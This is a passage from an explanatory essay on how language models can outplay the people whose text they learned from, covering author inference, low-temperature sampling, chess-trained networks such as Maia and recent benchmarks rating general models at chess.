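### One model, many writers

A text reveals more about its writer than skill. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer some of the beliefs and aims of whoever probably wrote the context, and that these inferences then shape what it writes. His simplest demonstration uses an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author.

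Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent fitted the second, and 36 per cent fitted only the third, which is close to the true proportions. A model that predicted the average author at every step would have mixed the two sets in nearly every article, because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. A linear probe on the network's activations partway through an article identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89 per cent of the time.

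He finds the same pattern in others' work on real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, had a single internal unit that predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Forcing that unit high made the generated reviews positive, and forcing it low made them negative.

The pseudonymous writer janus calls a model of this kind a simulator, in a passage quoted in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The comparison is with the laws of physics, which describe how a rock falls and how a person acts without being a rock or a person. The trained network is likewise a general rule for continuing text, and the characters and authors in its output are things the rule can produce. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how well a base model plays chess without saying whose game it is continuing.

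I find — 

Almost anyone could have written an opening as short as those two words. Andreas points out that a model continuing it starts without any particular author, and that each word it samples narrows down who the author could be. If the model samples a claim that rutabagas are sentient, the best prediction is what someone who believes this would write next, even if few people do.

Real models do this less neatly than the encyclopedia network. In an example from Andreas, GPT-3 continued a sentence in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. It repeated the sentence, then added that she had always made grilled cheese when the narrator was a child, a contradiction that no single author with a consistent story would write.

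### Can predicting a text take more ability than writing it?

The simulator view explains how a model can imitate a writer who is better than average. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting text can require more ability than the people who wrote it had.

His clearest example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. A person can write an entry by multiplying 53 and 61 and putting the product, 3233, first. A model reading from left to right is given 3233 and has to factor it to predict the rest. With very large primes, a computer can still multiply them easily, but there is no known practical way to factor the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT model to do so. He uses the example only to show that predicting text can be much harder than writing it.

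Ordinary text has milder versions of the same difficulty. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper would take a better grasp of the subject than the scientists had before the experiment. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict as it goes along. Mistakes can also be hard to predict. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who plays someone she knows well, errors included. She has to work out which errors that person would make, and she can do this without being equally error-prone.

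Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter said this confuses categories, because it compares a task, which anyone can do well or badly, with a level of performance. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering a narrower argument, that training on human text can't produce abilities humans lack. His point holds against that argument, because the loss keeps rewarding better predictions even after the model is more capable than the people it predicts. Another commenter saw no reason to think real networks can get that far, which is a separate question.

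The same commenter makes a reply that matters more for the "average human" claim: however able the predictor became, it would still use that ability to predict text. In the trap position, a perfect predictor of weak players gives the blunder a probability of 65 per cent. It may have to recognise the trap to arrive at that number, but anyone who samples from it still gets the blunder 65 per cent of the time, as often as a weak player would make it. The reply is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which is about what the model may be able to work out rather than what it writes. If both are right, a base model could have learned more about chess than its moves suggest, as Karvonen's had when it was tested after random openings.

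The list of primes also illustrates an exception to this reply. If a user types in their own number and lets the model continue, a perfect predictor would factor it, although the people who wrote the list could only multiply. This happens whenever a text opens with something its writer found out only at the end.

Chess files do this too, because the header with the result comes before the moves. Suppose that in the trap position White goes on to win 60 per cent of games after the sound move, 10 per cent after the blunder and 30 per cent after anything else. White then played the sound move in 0.192/0.287, or 67 per cent, of the games it won. The strong players choose that move only 60 per cent of the time, so a model with "White wins" in its header would play this position better than anyone it learned from. In practice the gain should usually be smaller, since one move seldom decides a game.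 A win for White is also evidence that Black will blunder, which a real opponent may not do.

### Labels with nothing behind them

A label works because the training data contain examples of what follows it. A user can enter a rating of 3500 into Allie's formula, which sets γ to −0.2 and gives 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. But ratings normally stop at around 3000, so the training data contain no games from which the model could learn how a 3500 player plays. It might play like the best players in its data, play a little better than them, or play nonsense.

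Asking for strong play in words has the same problem. A prompt can include a phrase like "the greatest chess player of all time", but journalists and novelists of ordinary playing strength wrote the passages that follow such phrases in the training text. The limit comes from the data rather than from human ability, so a model trained on the chess programs' games in the Lichess archive would have examples of some play that no person could match.

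Karvonen's skill vector gives some idea of what can happen when a model is pushed beyond the range of its examples. Adding a moderate amount of the vector improved his models' play, but adding far too much made them produce illegal moves and random characters.

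## When the most common choice beats the people who made it

Lowering the temperature can also make a model play better without changing its context. Whether it does depends on how people's mistakes are spread over the possible moves.

### Sharpening the mixture

A temperature T turns each probability p(y) into

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates z. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the calculation squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the ordinary position of the running example, the squares of 0.535, 0.26 and 0.205 are 0.286, 0.068 and 0.042. They add up to 0.396, so the sound move now has 0.286/0.396, or about 72 per cent.

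| | Ordinary: sound | Ordinary: blunder | Trap: sound | Trap: blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, T = 1 | 53.5% | 26% | 32% | 54.5% |
| Model, T = 0.5 | 72% | 17% | 25% | 71% |
| Model, T = 0.25 | 93% | 5% | 11% | 89% |
| Model, T near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weak players | 40% | 35% | 20% | 65% |
| Strong players | 85% | 5% | 60% | 30% |

In the ordinary position, the model plays the sound move as often as the strong players do once the temperature is lowered to about a third, and more often than either group near 0. In the trap position, the model does worse than both groups near 0, because it never plays the sound move and even the weak players do so one time in five.

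The formula raises the ratio between any two moves' probabilities to the power 1/T, so lowering the temperature makes the most common move more likely, whether or not it is good. The sound move doesn't need a majority; it only has to be more common than any single mistake. If 30 per cent of players find it and the other 70 per cent are spread evenly over ten different mistakes, each mistake has only 7 per cent, and a model near temperature 0 plays the sound move every time. But if most of that 70 per cent make the same mistake, the model makes it every time.

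The data doesn't have to include strong players. In the ordinary position, the weak players' most common choice is the sound move, which they play 40 per cent of the time. A model trained only on their games would play it every time near temperature 0, and so do better in that position than strong players it had never seen.

Real games contain both ordinary positions and traps. Let w be the fraction of positions that are ordinary. Near temperature 0 the model blunders in every trap and nowhere else, so its blunder rate is 1 − w. Weak players blunder at a rate of 0.35w + 0.65(1 − w), which is higher than the model's rate when more than half the positions are ordinary. Strong players blunder at a rate of 0.05w + 0.3(1 − w), which is higher than the model's rate only when there are more than 14 ordinary positions for every trap.

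### When a model can beat its best teacher

Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for a model that outperforms everyone who supplied its data. To define it, they give each move y in each position x a reward r(x, y), which could be the chance of winning after that move. R(f) is the average reward that a player f earns over a set of test positions. With k players f_1 to f_k in the data, transcendence means

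R(model) > max R(f_i)

so the model has to beat the best contributor, which is much harder than beating the average one.

At temperature 1 it can't, because the model's move probabilities are then the average of the players', and average reward is linear in them:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

Unequal shares, such as the 70 and 30 per cent in the running example, lead to the same conclusion as long as they don't change from one position to the next.

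Lowering the temperature breaks the linearity. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling beats the best contributor at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always playing the most common move does. As the temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most common move (split evenly if there is a tie), so the model's average reward approaches that of a player who always chooses it. If this limit exceeds the best contributor's reward, then the model's reward also exceeds the best contributor's at every low enough temperature.

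The condition applies to the average over all test positions, so the model can do worse in some positions and still do better overall. The 14 to 1 ratio in the running example is this condition when only blunders count.

Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which the most common choice is better than the people who made it. In one, a single player knows the best move but often plays at random instead. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the player moves at random nine times in ten. The player then makes the best move 13 per cent of the time (10 per cent deliberately and 3 per cent by chance) and each other move 3 per cent of the time. A model that learned from this player and always chose the most common move would therefore play perfectly.

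In the other case, the data comes from several specialists, such as ten players who are each perfect in a different tenth of all positions and move at random elsewhere. In every position, the best move again gets 13 per cent of the choices and each other move gets 3 per cent, so a model that picks the most common move plays perfectly, although none of the players does.

Both cases assume that people make mistakes at random, but chess players mostly don't. They tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a piece that looks free or missing a long diagonal. We need data to tell whether real players' errors meet the theorem's conditions.

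### Models trained only on weak players' games

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from January to October 2023, removing every game with a player rated above a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model at about 1450. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. Even at 1450, the 1000 model should win more than 90 per cent of the points against the strongest player it learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

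Stockfish's ratings came from games against other programs, but they would have to be off by several hundred points to explain away the result for the lowest cap.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each alternative.

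| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain per move is only about 2 percentage points, and even at the lowest temperature the model finds the best move less than a third of the time. But in some positions the gain is more than 5 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that large improvements in a few positions matter more than small ones in many. In one of their examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and Black loses a lot of material unless the rook goes to e4. As the temperature falls, the probability concentrates on that move.

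This fits how weak players lose. They often play reasonably for a while and then make one serious blunder. If a thousand such players blunder in different ways, a model that always picks the most common move avoids most of their blunders without understanding more than the better players among them did.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its data were too uniform. They think a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player with random errors added, but that 1500 players don't differ from 2000 players in this way. To test this, they measured how much players disagree in positions that occur more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. They divided the entropy of the moves played by its maximum, so that 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means every legal move is equally common. Disagreement was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest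 in the data capped at 1500.

The result points the right way, but I would put limited weight on it if the question is whether errors are scattered — 

entropy counts every kind of disagreement, including disagreement between equally good openings. The two positions in the running example have almost the same entropy (1.01 and 0.97 nats), yet lowering the temperature helps in one and hurts in the other.

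Another, simpler explanation is that a network of this size may not be able to play much above 1500 after this much training. All three models ended up at around that rating or below. Karvonen's 50-million-parameter model learned from games with a typical Lichess range of ratings, yet its score against Stockfish's lowest level implies only about 1400 on his scale. Training a much larger model on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

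Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved their answers too. They caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't, since the move it picks is one that people already play.

### Maia, a committee of players at one level

Maia's designers wanted a chess program that plays like people of a chosen strength, but found that it played better than those people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in its band. The networks' design comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, but they learn to predict the human's next move instead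 of the best one.

Maia plays whatever move it rates as most likely, given the position and the last six moves by each side, without searching ahead. Including the recent moves made its predictions about 3 percentage points more accurate, while adding a small search made them 5 to 10 points less accurate. Each network predicts best for players near its own rating band, usually one band higher. The 1100 network, for example, does best on players in the 1200s, predicting 50.8 per cent of their moves correctly.

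Maia always plays the most likely move, so it in effect runs at temperature 0. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that this is why each version plays above its rating band. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

It is hard to say how far above. chessbenchllm, a site that rates language models by their games against engines and each other, uses two of the Maia networks as fixed reference points. The third column below shows their ratings in the site's November 2026 table. The last column comes from the online games Zhang, Jacob and colleagues used to test Allie, in which Maia always played with the network closest to its opponent's rating.

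| Network | Players it learned from | Lichess Classical rating | Performance in blitz against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 1100–1199 | 1628 | 1251, against players around 1100 |
| Maia-1900 | 1900–1999 | 1816 | 2138, against players around 2500 |

The third column puts Maia-1100 more than 400 points above its band and Maia-1900 about 100 points below, but these ratings are not directly comparable with the bands because Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of game. According to chessbenchllm, its figures are frozen ratings from the bots' games at Classical, the slowest format, while the training bands come from a mix of formats. The bots also get help from opening books on Lichess, because the networks would otherwise play the same moves every time, according to the project's page, *maia chess*.

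The blitz figures allow a fairer comparison, and they reverse the result for Maia-1900. One weakness is that Maia-1900's blitz figure comes from games against far stronger people. The two sources agree only that Maia-1100 plays better than the players it learned from, by between 50 and 500 rating points.

Comparing Maia with Allie gives a rough check on the cause. Against the same players rated around 1100, the version of Allie that samples at temperature 1 performed at 1134, close to their level and 117 points below Maia. The networks differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. Against players rated around 2500, Allie gained a similar number of points by always choosing the most likely move, but it still performed well below their level.

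Maia also shows that people share many of their errors. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts that move more than a quarter of the time. They also give a real trap position where moving a pawn to b6 is tempting but wrong. The networks for rating bands below about 1500 choose b6 and the higher ones don't, so a committee of players below that level would play it every time.

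Such turning points are only approximate, because a network's top choice reflects its own errors as well as the players'. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that the nine networks can get a position right at one level, wrong at the next and then right again. In a random sample, the probability that the original networks gave the correct move rose steadily from band to band in only 1 per cent of positions, compared with 27 per cent for Maia-2, a single network for all levels.

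Later versions of Maia predict people's moves better but still miss many of them. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 picks the move a person played in 57.1 per cent of positions from Lichess blitz games, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia. If Maia-3 always played its top prediction, it would still differ from the person's move in more than four positions out of ten. It would make the best available guess at each move but reproduce the variety of people's play poorly.

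### Specialists and combined knowledge

Cancelling errors is one of three ways Abreu and colleagues think a model can outdo its sources. In their simulation, each of 100 writers knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on the writers' text answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly near temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 writers agreed on the right answer, and the other 80 gave scattered answers. If 40 of those 80 had shared one misconception, the model would have repeated it.

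Abreu and colleagues think that shared misconceptions are common among non-experts, which makes their second route important. This is the case of the lawyers and cryptographers who write mostly about their own subjects, and it works even at temperature 1. For two writers a and b, they show that the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each does on a question and g is each one's share of the text about it. In words, the better writer on a subject must tend to be the one who writes more about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about cryptography 10 per cent, and a cryptographer is the reverse. If each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own subject, the model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent of the time, on both. Either writer alone would average 50 per cent.

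In the experiment, each simulated writer knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model's accuracy was close to perfect when there were enough writers and each wrote mostly about what they knew.

The third route goes beyond voting, because it produces answers that no writer in the data had. One writer might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that town. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on such separate facts, along with examples of how to combine two facts from a single writer. The model then combined facts from different writers correctly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60 per cent right.

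### Voting over a model's own answers

A user can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common final answer, instead of lowering the temperature. Abreu and colleagues cite two papers, from 2023 and 2024, in which this majority vote improved language models' results. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues call the method self-consistency and apply it to models that write out their reasoning.

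A vote over answers can succeed where a low temperature fails. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of writing one line of working that leads to the wrong answer, 42, and a 20 per cent chance of writing each of three other lines that lead to the right answer, 48. A low temperature favours the single likeliest line, which gives 42, but 48 wins the vote with 60 per cent.

The same difference affects the chess models of Zhang and colleagues, which write their moves one character at a time. If a queen move has a probability of 40 per cent and three knight moves have 15 per cent each, the queen move is the most common choice, but near temperature 0 the model starts with N, because the knight moves together have 45 per cent. A low temperature therefore only approximates the vote in the theorem.

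When errors are shared, voting has the same weakness as a low temperature. With 100 samples from the mixture in the running example, the sound move would win the vote more than 99 per cent of the time in the ordinary position, and the blunder would win about 99 per cent of the time in the trap. More samples make the outcome more certain in both cases. The size of the majority does not help to tell the two cases apart, because the winning move gets about 53.5 per cent of the votes when it is right and 54.5 per cent when it is wrong.

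## How strongly language models play chess

Chess is a tiny part of the text that a general language model learns from, so results for small networks trained only on chess games don't carry over to ChatGPT or Gemini. The measured strength of general models ranges from worse than picking moves at random to the level of a strong club player. One model from 2023 still outranks most later models.

### The odd case of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

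In January 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander published a game he had played against a version of GPT-2 that enthusiasts had trained further on chess notation. GPT-2 lost its queen for nothing. Alexander, who plays once every couple of years, lost a rook in much the same way and eventually won. Later that year, *The Chess Transformer*, by Noever and colleagues, reported that GPT-2 played recognisable openings after further training on 2.8 million games.

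GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was far stronger. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of games between GPT models and chess engines and estimated its Elo rating at about 1750, although it made an illegal move in 16 per cent of its games. The chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less reliable. A year later, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, by the blogger Dynomight, tested a wider range of models against Stockfish's lowest level. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did very well, and all the other models did badly, including the newer GPT-4o.

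The prompt explains part of this. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct receives a game record and continues it, which is how chess usually appears in training text, while a chat model receives a request to choose a move. In a follow-up post, Dynomight got much better play from GPT-4o by making it write out the whole game so far before adding its move. A few short examples also helped, but a list of the legal moves made its play worse. GPT-4o had evidently learned more chess than it showed with an ordinary prompt, just as Karvonen's networks had learned more than they showed in games that started from random openings.

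Acher concluded that post-training GPT models for chat makes them worse at chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was post-trained too, so the decline would have to come from training for conversation in particular. But chat training can't fully explain why language models play badly, because Dynomight found that open models such as Llama did so even as base models.

The third explanation is better chess data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, uses chess puzzles as one of its tasks. An appendix mentions that GPT-4's training text included games in PGN, but only games by players rated 1800 or higher. A filter like that improves the whole mixture, as in the running example.

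But the appendix is about GPT-4, which is one of the chat models that play badly. If the weaker model had the filter too, the filter alone can't explain why another model beats it. I think OpenAI's models learned from unusually good chess data but show most of what they learned only when the prompt is written as a game record. Dynomight holds a similar view.

The small networks described earlier make this plausible. With only 50 million parameters, they reached a rating of about 1400 to 1500 after training only on games, so the amount of chess in the data may matter more than the size of the model. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the filtered games, it plays slightly below the weakest people in its data. That comparison is rough, because the appendix doesn't identify the rating pool. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model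 learned from those games.

### Playing against random moves

Maxim Saplin started the LLM Chess test in 2024 with an opponent that picks legal moves at random. He expected a person with reasonable chess skills to beat this opponent easily, but no language model won a game in the first version. Kolasani and colleagues later extended the test to reasoning models.

In this version, the model plays 30 games with Black. At each turn it can get a drawing of the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It gets no record of the earlier moves. It loses if it hasn't moved after ten exchanges, or if it gives three invalid responses in one exchange. The game is a draw if neither side has won after 100 moves each.

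| Outcome for the language model | 15 reasoning models | 29 non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by breaking the procedure | 24.4% | 71.9% |

These averages cover only models that scored above zero. Another 35 models lost every game by breaking the procedure, so the results for all models together are worse.

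The non-reasoning models played very poor chess, although bad moves did not cause most of their losses. In the 28 per cent of games they completed, they won about 2.5 per cent and lost about 10 per cent. When Saplin had two random players play 1,000 games, White won 10.5 per cent. As a group, the non-reasoning models were therefore about as likely to get checkmated as a player moving at random. Qwen2.5-Max followed the procedure perfectly but drew 29 of its 30 games and won none.

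Reasoning models also choose better individual moves than non-reasoning models. GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31.3 per cent of its moves and chose Stockfish's top move on 4.1 per cent. The reasoning model o4-mini, on its medium setting, blundered on 4.2 per cent and chose Stockfish's top move on 19.5 per cent. Kolasani and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, so the non-reasoning models played badly even though the sampling already favoured their most likely choices.

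Some of the weakness comes from the procedure. Kolasani and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, both on their low settings, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The figures are the percentage of available points each model scored against the random player.

| Version of the test | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Standard, plus a list of earlier moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |
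| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board as a FEN string | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN string, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Each figure comes from 30 games, so differences of about ten points may be chance. The jump for o4-mini when it no longer had to ask for information is larger than that. In another experiment, reasoning models that often broke the procedure, such as DeepSeek-R1, proposed answers. GPT-4.1-mini, which couldn't play but could follow instructions, turned them into a final response. Every game then finished properly, and the combination won far more often than the reasoning models had alone.

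Kolasani and colleagues criticise Acher's and Dynomight's work for relying on few models and idealised prompts. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model plays when someone simply asks it to. But a prompt that looks like the training text is the better test of what the model learned from that text, and LLM Chess leaves out the move list that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues.

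### A rating of 758 for o3

The best reasoning models beat the random player nearly every time, so Kolasani and colleagues tested some of them against a stronger opponent, Komodo's Dragon engine. Its lowest level corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125 points. OpenAI's o3, on its low setting, had the highest rating of the models tested, 758, somewhat above the average Chess.com user's 611.

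That number probably understates how well o3 chose its moves. By the Elo formula, its score of 71.9 per cent against level 5, rated 750, implies a rating of about 913, and its 3 per cent against level 10, rated 1375, implies about 771. Yet its rating across all games was only 723, before the researchers added 35 points because it always played Black, so it must have done worse than expected against at least one of the four weakest levels.

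Timeouts are a likely reason. Kolasani and colleagues excluded games with technical faults from the results against the random player but kept them in the results against the engine. A model that times out in a fifth of its games can't score more than 80 per cent against any opponent, however weak, and the lost points lower its rating as if it had played badly.

By June 2026, Kolasani and colleagues had changed the method for the project's online leaderboard and were calculating ratings from games against both Dragon and the random player, whose rating they had first measured against the engine. A model that wins or loses every game gets no rating, because no finite number fits such a result.

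### Tournaments between models

Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena in August 2025 with an eight-model exhibition tournament, in which o3 beat Grok 4 in the final. A separate ranking used more than 40 games for each pair of models. The models received only text, had no tools, and submitted moves without a prior legality check. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the organisers estimated human-equivalent ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

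Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings in February 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, but the independent results below also put both Gemini 3 models far above o3.

Kelly also argues that language models play like humans, by pattern recognition and intuition instead of an engine's enormous search, and cites their written reasoning, which mentions pawn structure and king safety. This is weak evidence, because chess books are full of such terms and a model could use them to explain a move it had chosen in some other way.

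### Ratings for more than a hundred models and settings

The broadest set of ratings comes from chessbenchllm. Its players with fixed ratings are the two Maia networks, a stronger engine called Eubos and a random player. Each model gets the position in FEN, a drawing of the board, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning, if any. The table shows a selection of ratings from 15 November 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it moves.

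| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
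| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 1010 | 657 to 1364 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 (no thinking) | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (no thinking) | 175 | 26 to 324 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 |

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the best non-reasoning model. GPT-5.2 without thinking, released two years later, is rated about 1,000 points lower. Nineteen entries are rated higher, all of them reasoning models and fourteen of them Google's, but only nine have a rating interval entirely above that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct costs about 4 cents a game, compared with nearly $4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its high setting.

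Claude Opus 4.5's chess rating is more than 800 points higher when it reasons before moving. The rating formula predicts that the reasoning version would score about 99 per cent of the available points in games against the non-reasoning version. Both versions have the same name and presumably use the same trained network, so any description of how well "Claude" plays chess needs to include whether it reasoned before moving.

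Extra thinking doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 has ratings of 523, 464, 378 and 501 on its low, medium, high and extra-high settings, all close to the random player. Each rating is based on at least 38 games, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them. The previous version, GPT-5.4, reached 1148 on its high setting. I haven't seen a good explanation of why GPT-5.5 plays so much worse.

The wide intervals matter most at the top of the table. Gemini 4 Carbon's medium setting leads after only 13 games, with seven wins, five losses and a draw. Its high setting is rated lower, at 2101, but that rating comes from a single loss and has an interval of almost a thousand points. At the bottom, four models that lost all their games, between one and five each, are rated exactly −48, which reflects the rating system's starting assumptions more than their play.

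### How a model can rank below random moves

Seventy of the 136 language-model entries on chessbenchllm are rated below a player that picks legal moves at random. Their moves aren't necessarily worse, because a language model forfeits if it plays a second illegal move after a warning.

GPT-4's first attempt at a move was legal 86.9 per cent of the time. If attempts are independent and two illegal attempts on the same turn forfeit the game, GPT-4 has a 1.7 per cent chance (0.131 squared) of forfeiting each turn and would forfeit about half its games over 40 moves. If illegal attempts are counted across the whole game, as they are under FIDE's rules, it would forfeit about 97 per cent of them. Under either rule, illegal moves alone can make a model with some chess skill lose to an unskilled opponent.

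GPT-4 won 96 games, lost 108 and drew none, and the random player won 1,458, lost 485 and drew only 60. The lack of draws is consistent with many games ending in forfeits. Without forfeits, games between such weak players would mostly be drawn, since a player who can't plan rarely checkmates anyone.

chessbenchllm also assigns the random player its rating of 400, because that is the lowest rating Lichess gives. A negative rating has no special meaning on this scale.

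### Single positions instead of whole games

Testing models on single positions avoids most of the problems with forfeits. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has 100 positions with one best move each. To create them, a program played six random moves for each side and then let a weakened Stockfish continue. Full-strength Stockfish picked out positions where the weakened version had missed the only best move, and the program discarded those where that move was an obvious capture.

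These positions appear nowhere else, so a model can't have seen the answers. The random openings also make them unlike most human games. The model gets the position in FEN and may write up to a million tokens before it submits a move. It scores only if its move exactly matches the answer.

Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles without help:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
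| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| B | 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 |
| E | 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 |

The first four ratings are from the US Chess Federation. Twenty puzzles are too few to measure a player's ability precisely. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 53 to 89 per cent, which may be why player C scored much lower than player B despite having a higher rating.

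When Epoch AI released the test in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40 per cent. Doroshenko (2026) later reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 58.6 per cent. By November 2026 the best score was 79 per cent, according to Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which compares that model with others. This last figure comes from a revised version of the test, so it isn't exactly comparable with the earlier two, but Epoch AI found scores on the two versions broadly similar.

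The best model scored 79 per cent on all 100 puzzles, but models score an average of 5.4 points lower on the puzzles that people tried. A similar drop would take the best model to about 74 per cent, which seems to put it about level with the two best people.

A model's strength on chess puzzles can differ greatly from its strength in games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51 per cent on the puzzles. Epoch AI lists 60 per cent for an OpenAI model dated 11 December 2025, the day GPT-5.2 was released. Yet on chessbenchllm, GPT-5.2 on its high setting has a rating of 1072, more than a thousand points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same setting. The two tests may have allowed GPT-5.2 different amounts of thinking. Consistency also matters far more in games. A player who solves 60 out of 100 hard positions does well on the puzzles, but will lose most games if they also blunder away a piece every twenty moves.

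### One model, three ratings

The results for o3 look contradictory:

| Test | Rating of o3 | Scale | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess | 758 (low setting) | engine levels matched to Chess.com | board and legal moves on request, no earlier moves |
| chessbenchllm | 1334 | Lichess Classical | position, board drawing and earlier moves |
| Game Arena | 1686 | organisers' estimate of a human rating | text only, no tools |

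Much of the difference between the first two ratings comes from where each scale puts its zero. The random player is rated −122 on LLM Chess and 400 on chessbenchllm, which puts o3 880 points above the random player on the first scale and 934 above it on the second. This close agreement may be partly luck, because the 400 is an assigned figure and o3's interval on chessbenchllm is about 500 points wide. Still, the gap of almost 600 points between o3's two ratings doesn't mean that it played that much better on chessbenchllm.

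Game Arena had no random player to measure from, so its figure can't be checked in the same way. The estimate depends on how the organisers converted results between models into human ratings, and the models also worked under different rules. Doroshenko lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on another leaderboard in April 2026, compared with 2037 and 2178 for its medium and high settings on chessbenchllm. We should expect tests to differ by about one or two hundred points even when nothing has gone wrong.

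### Which models play like amateurs

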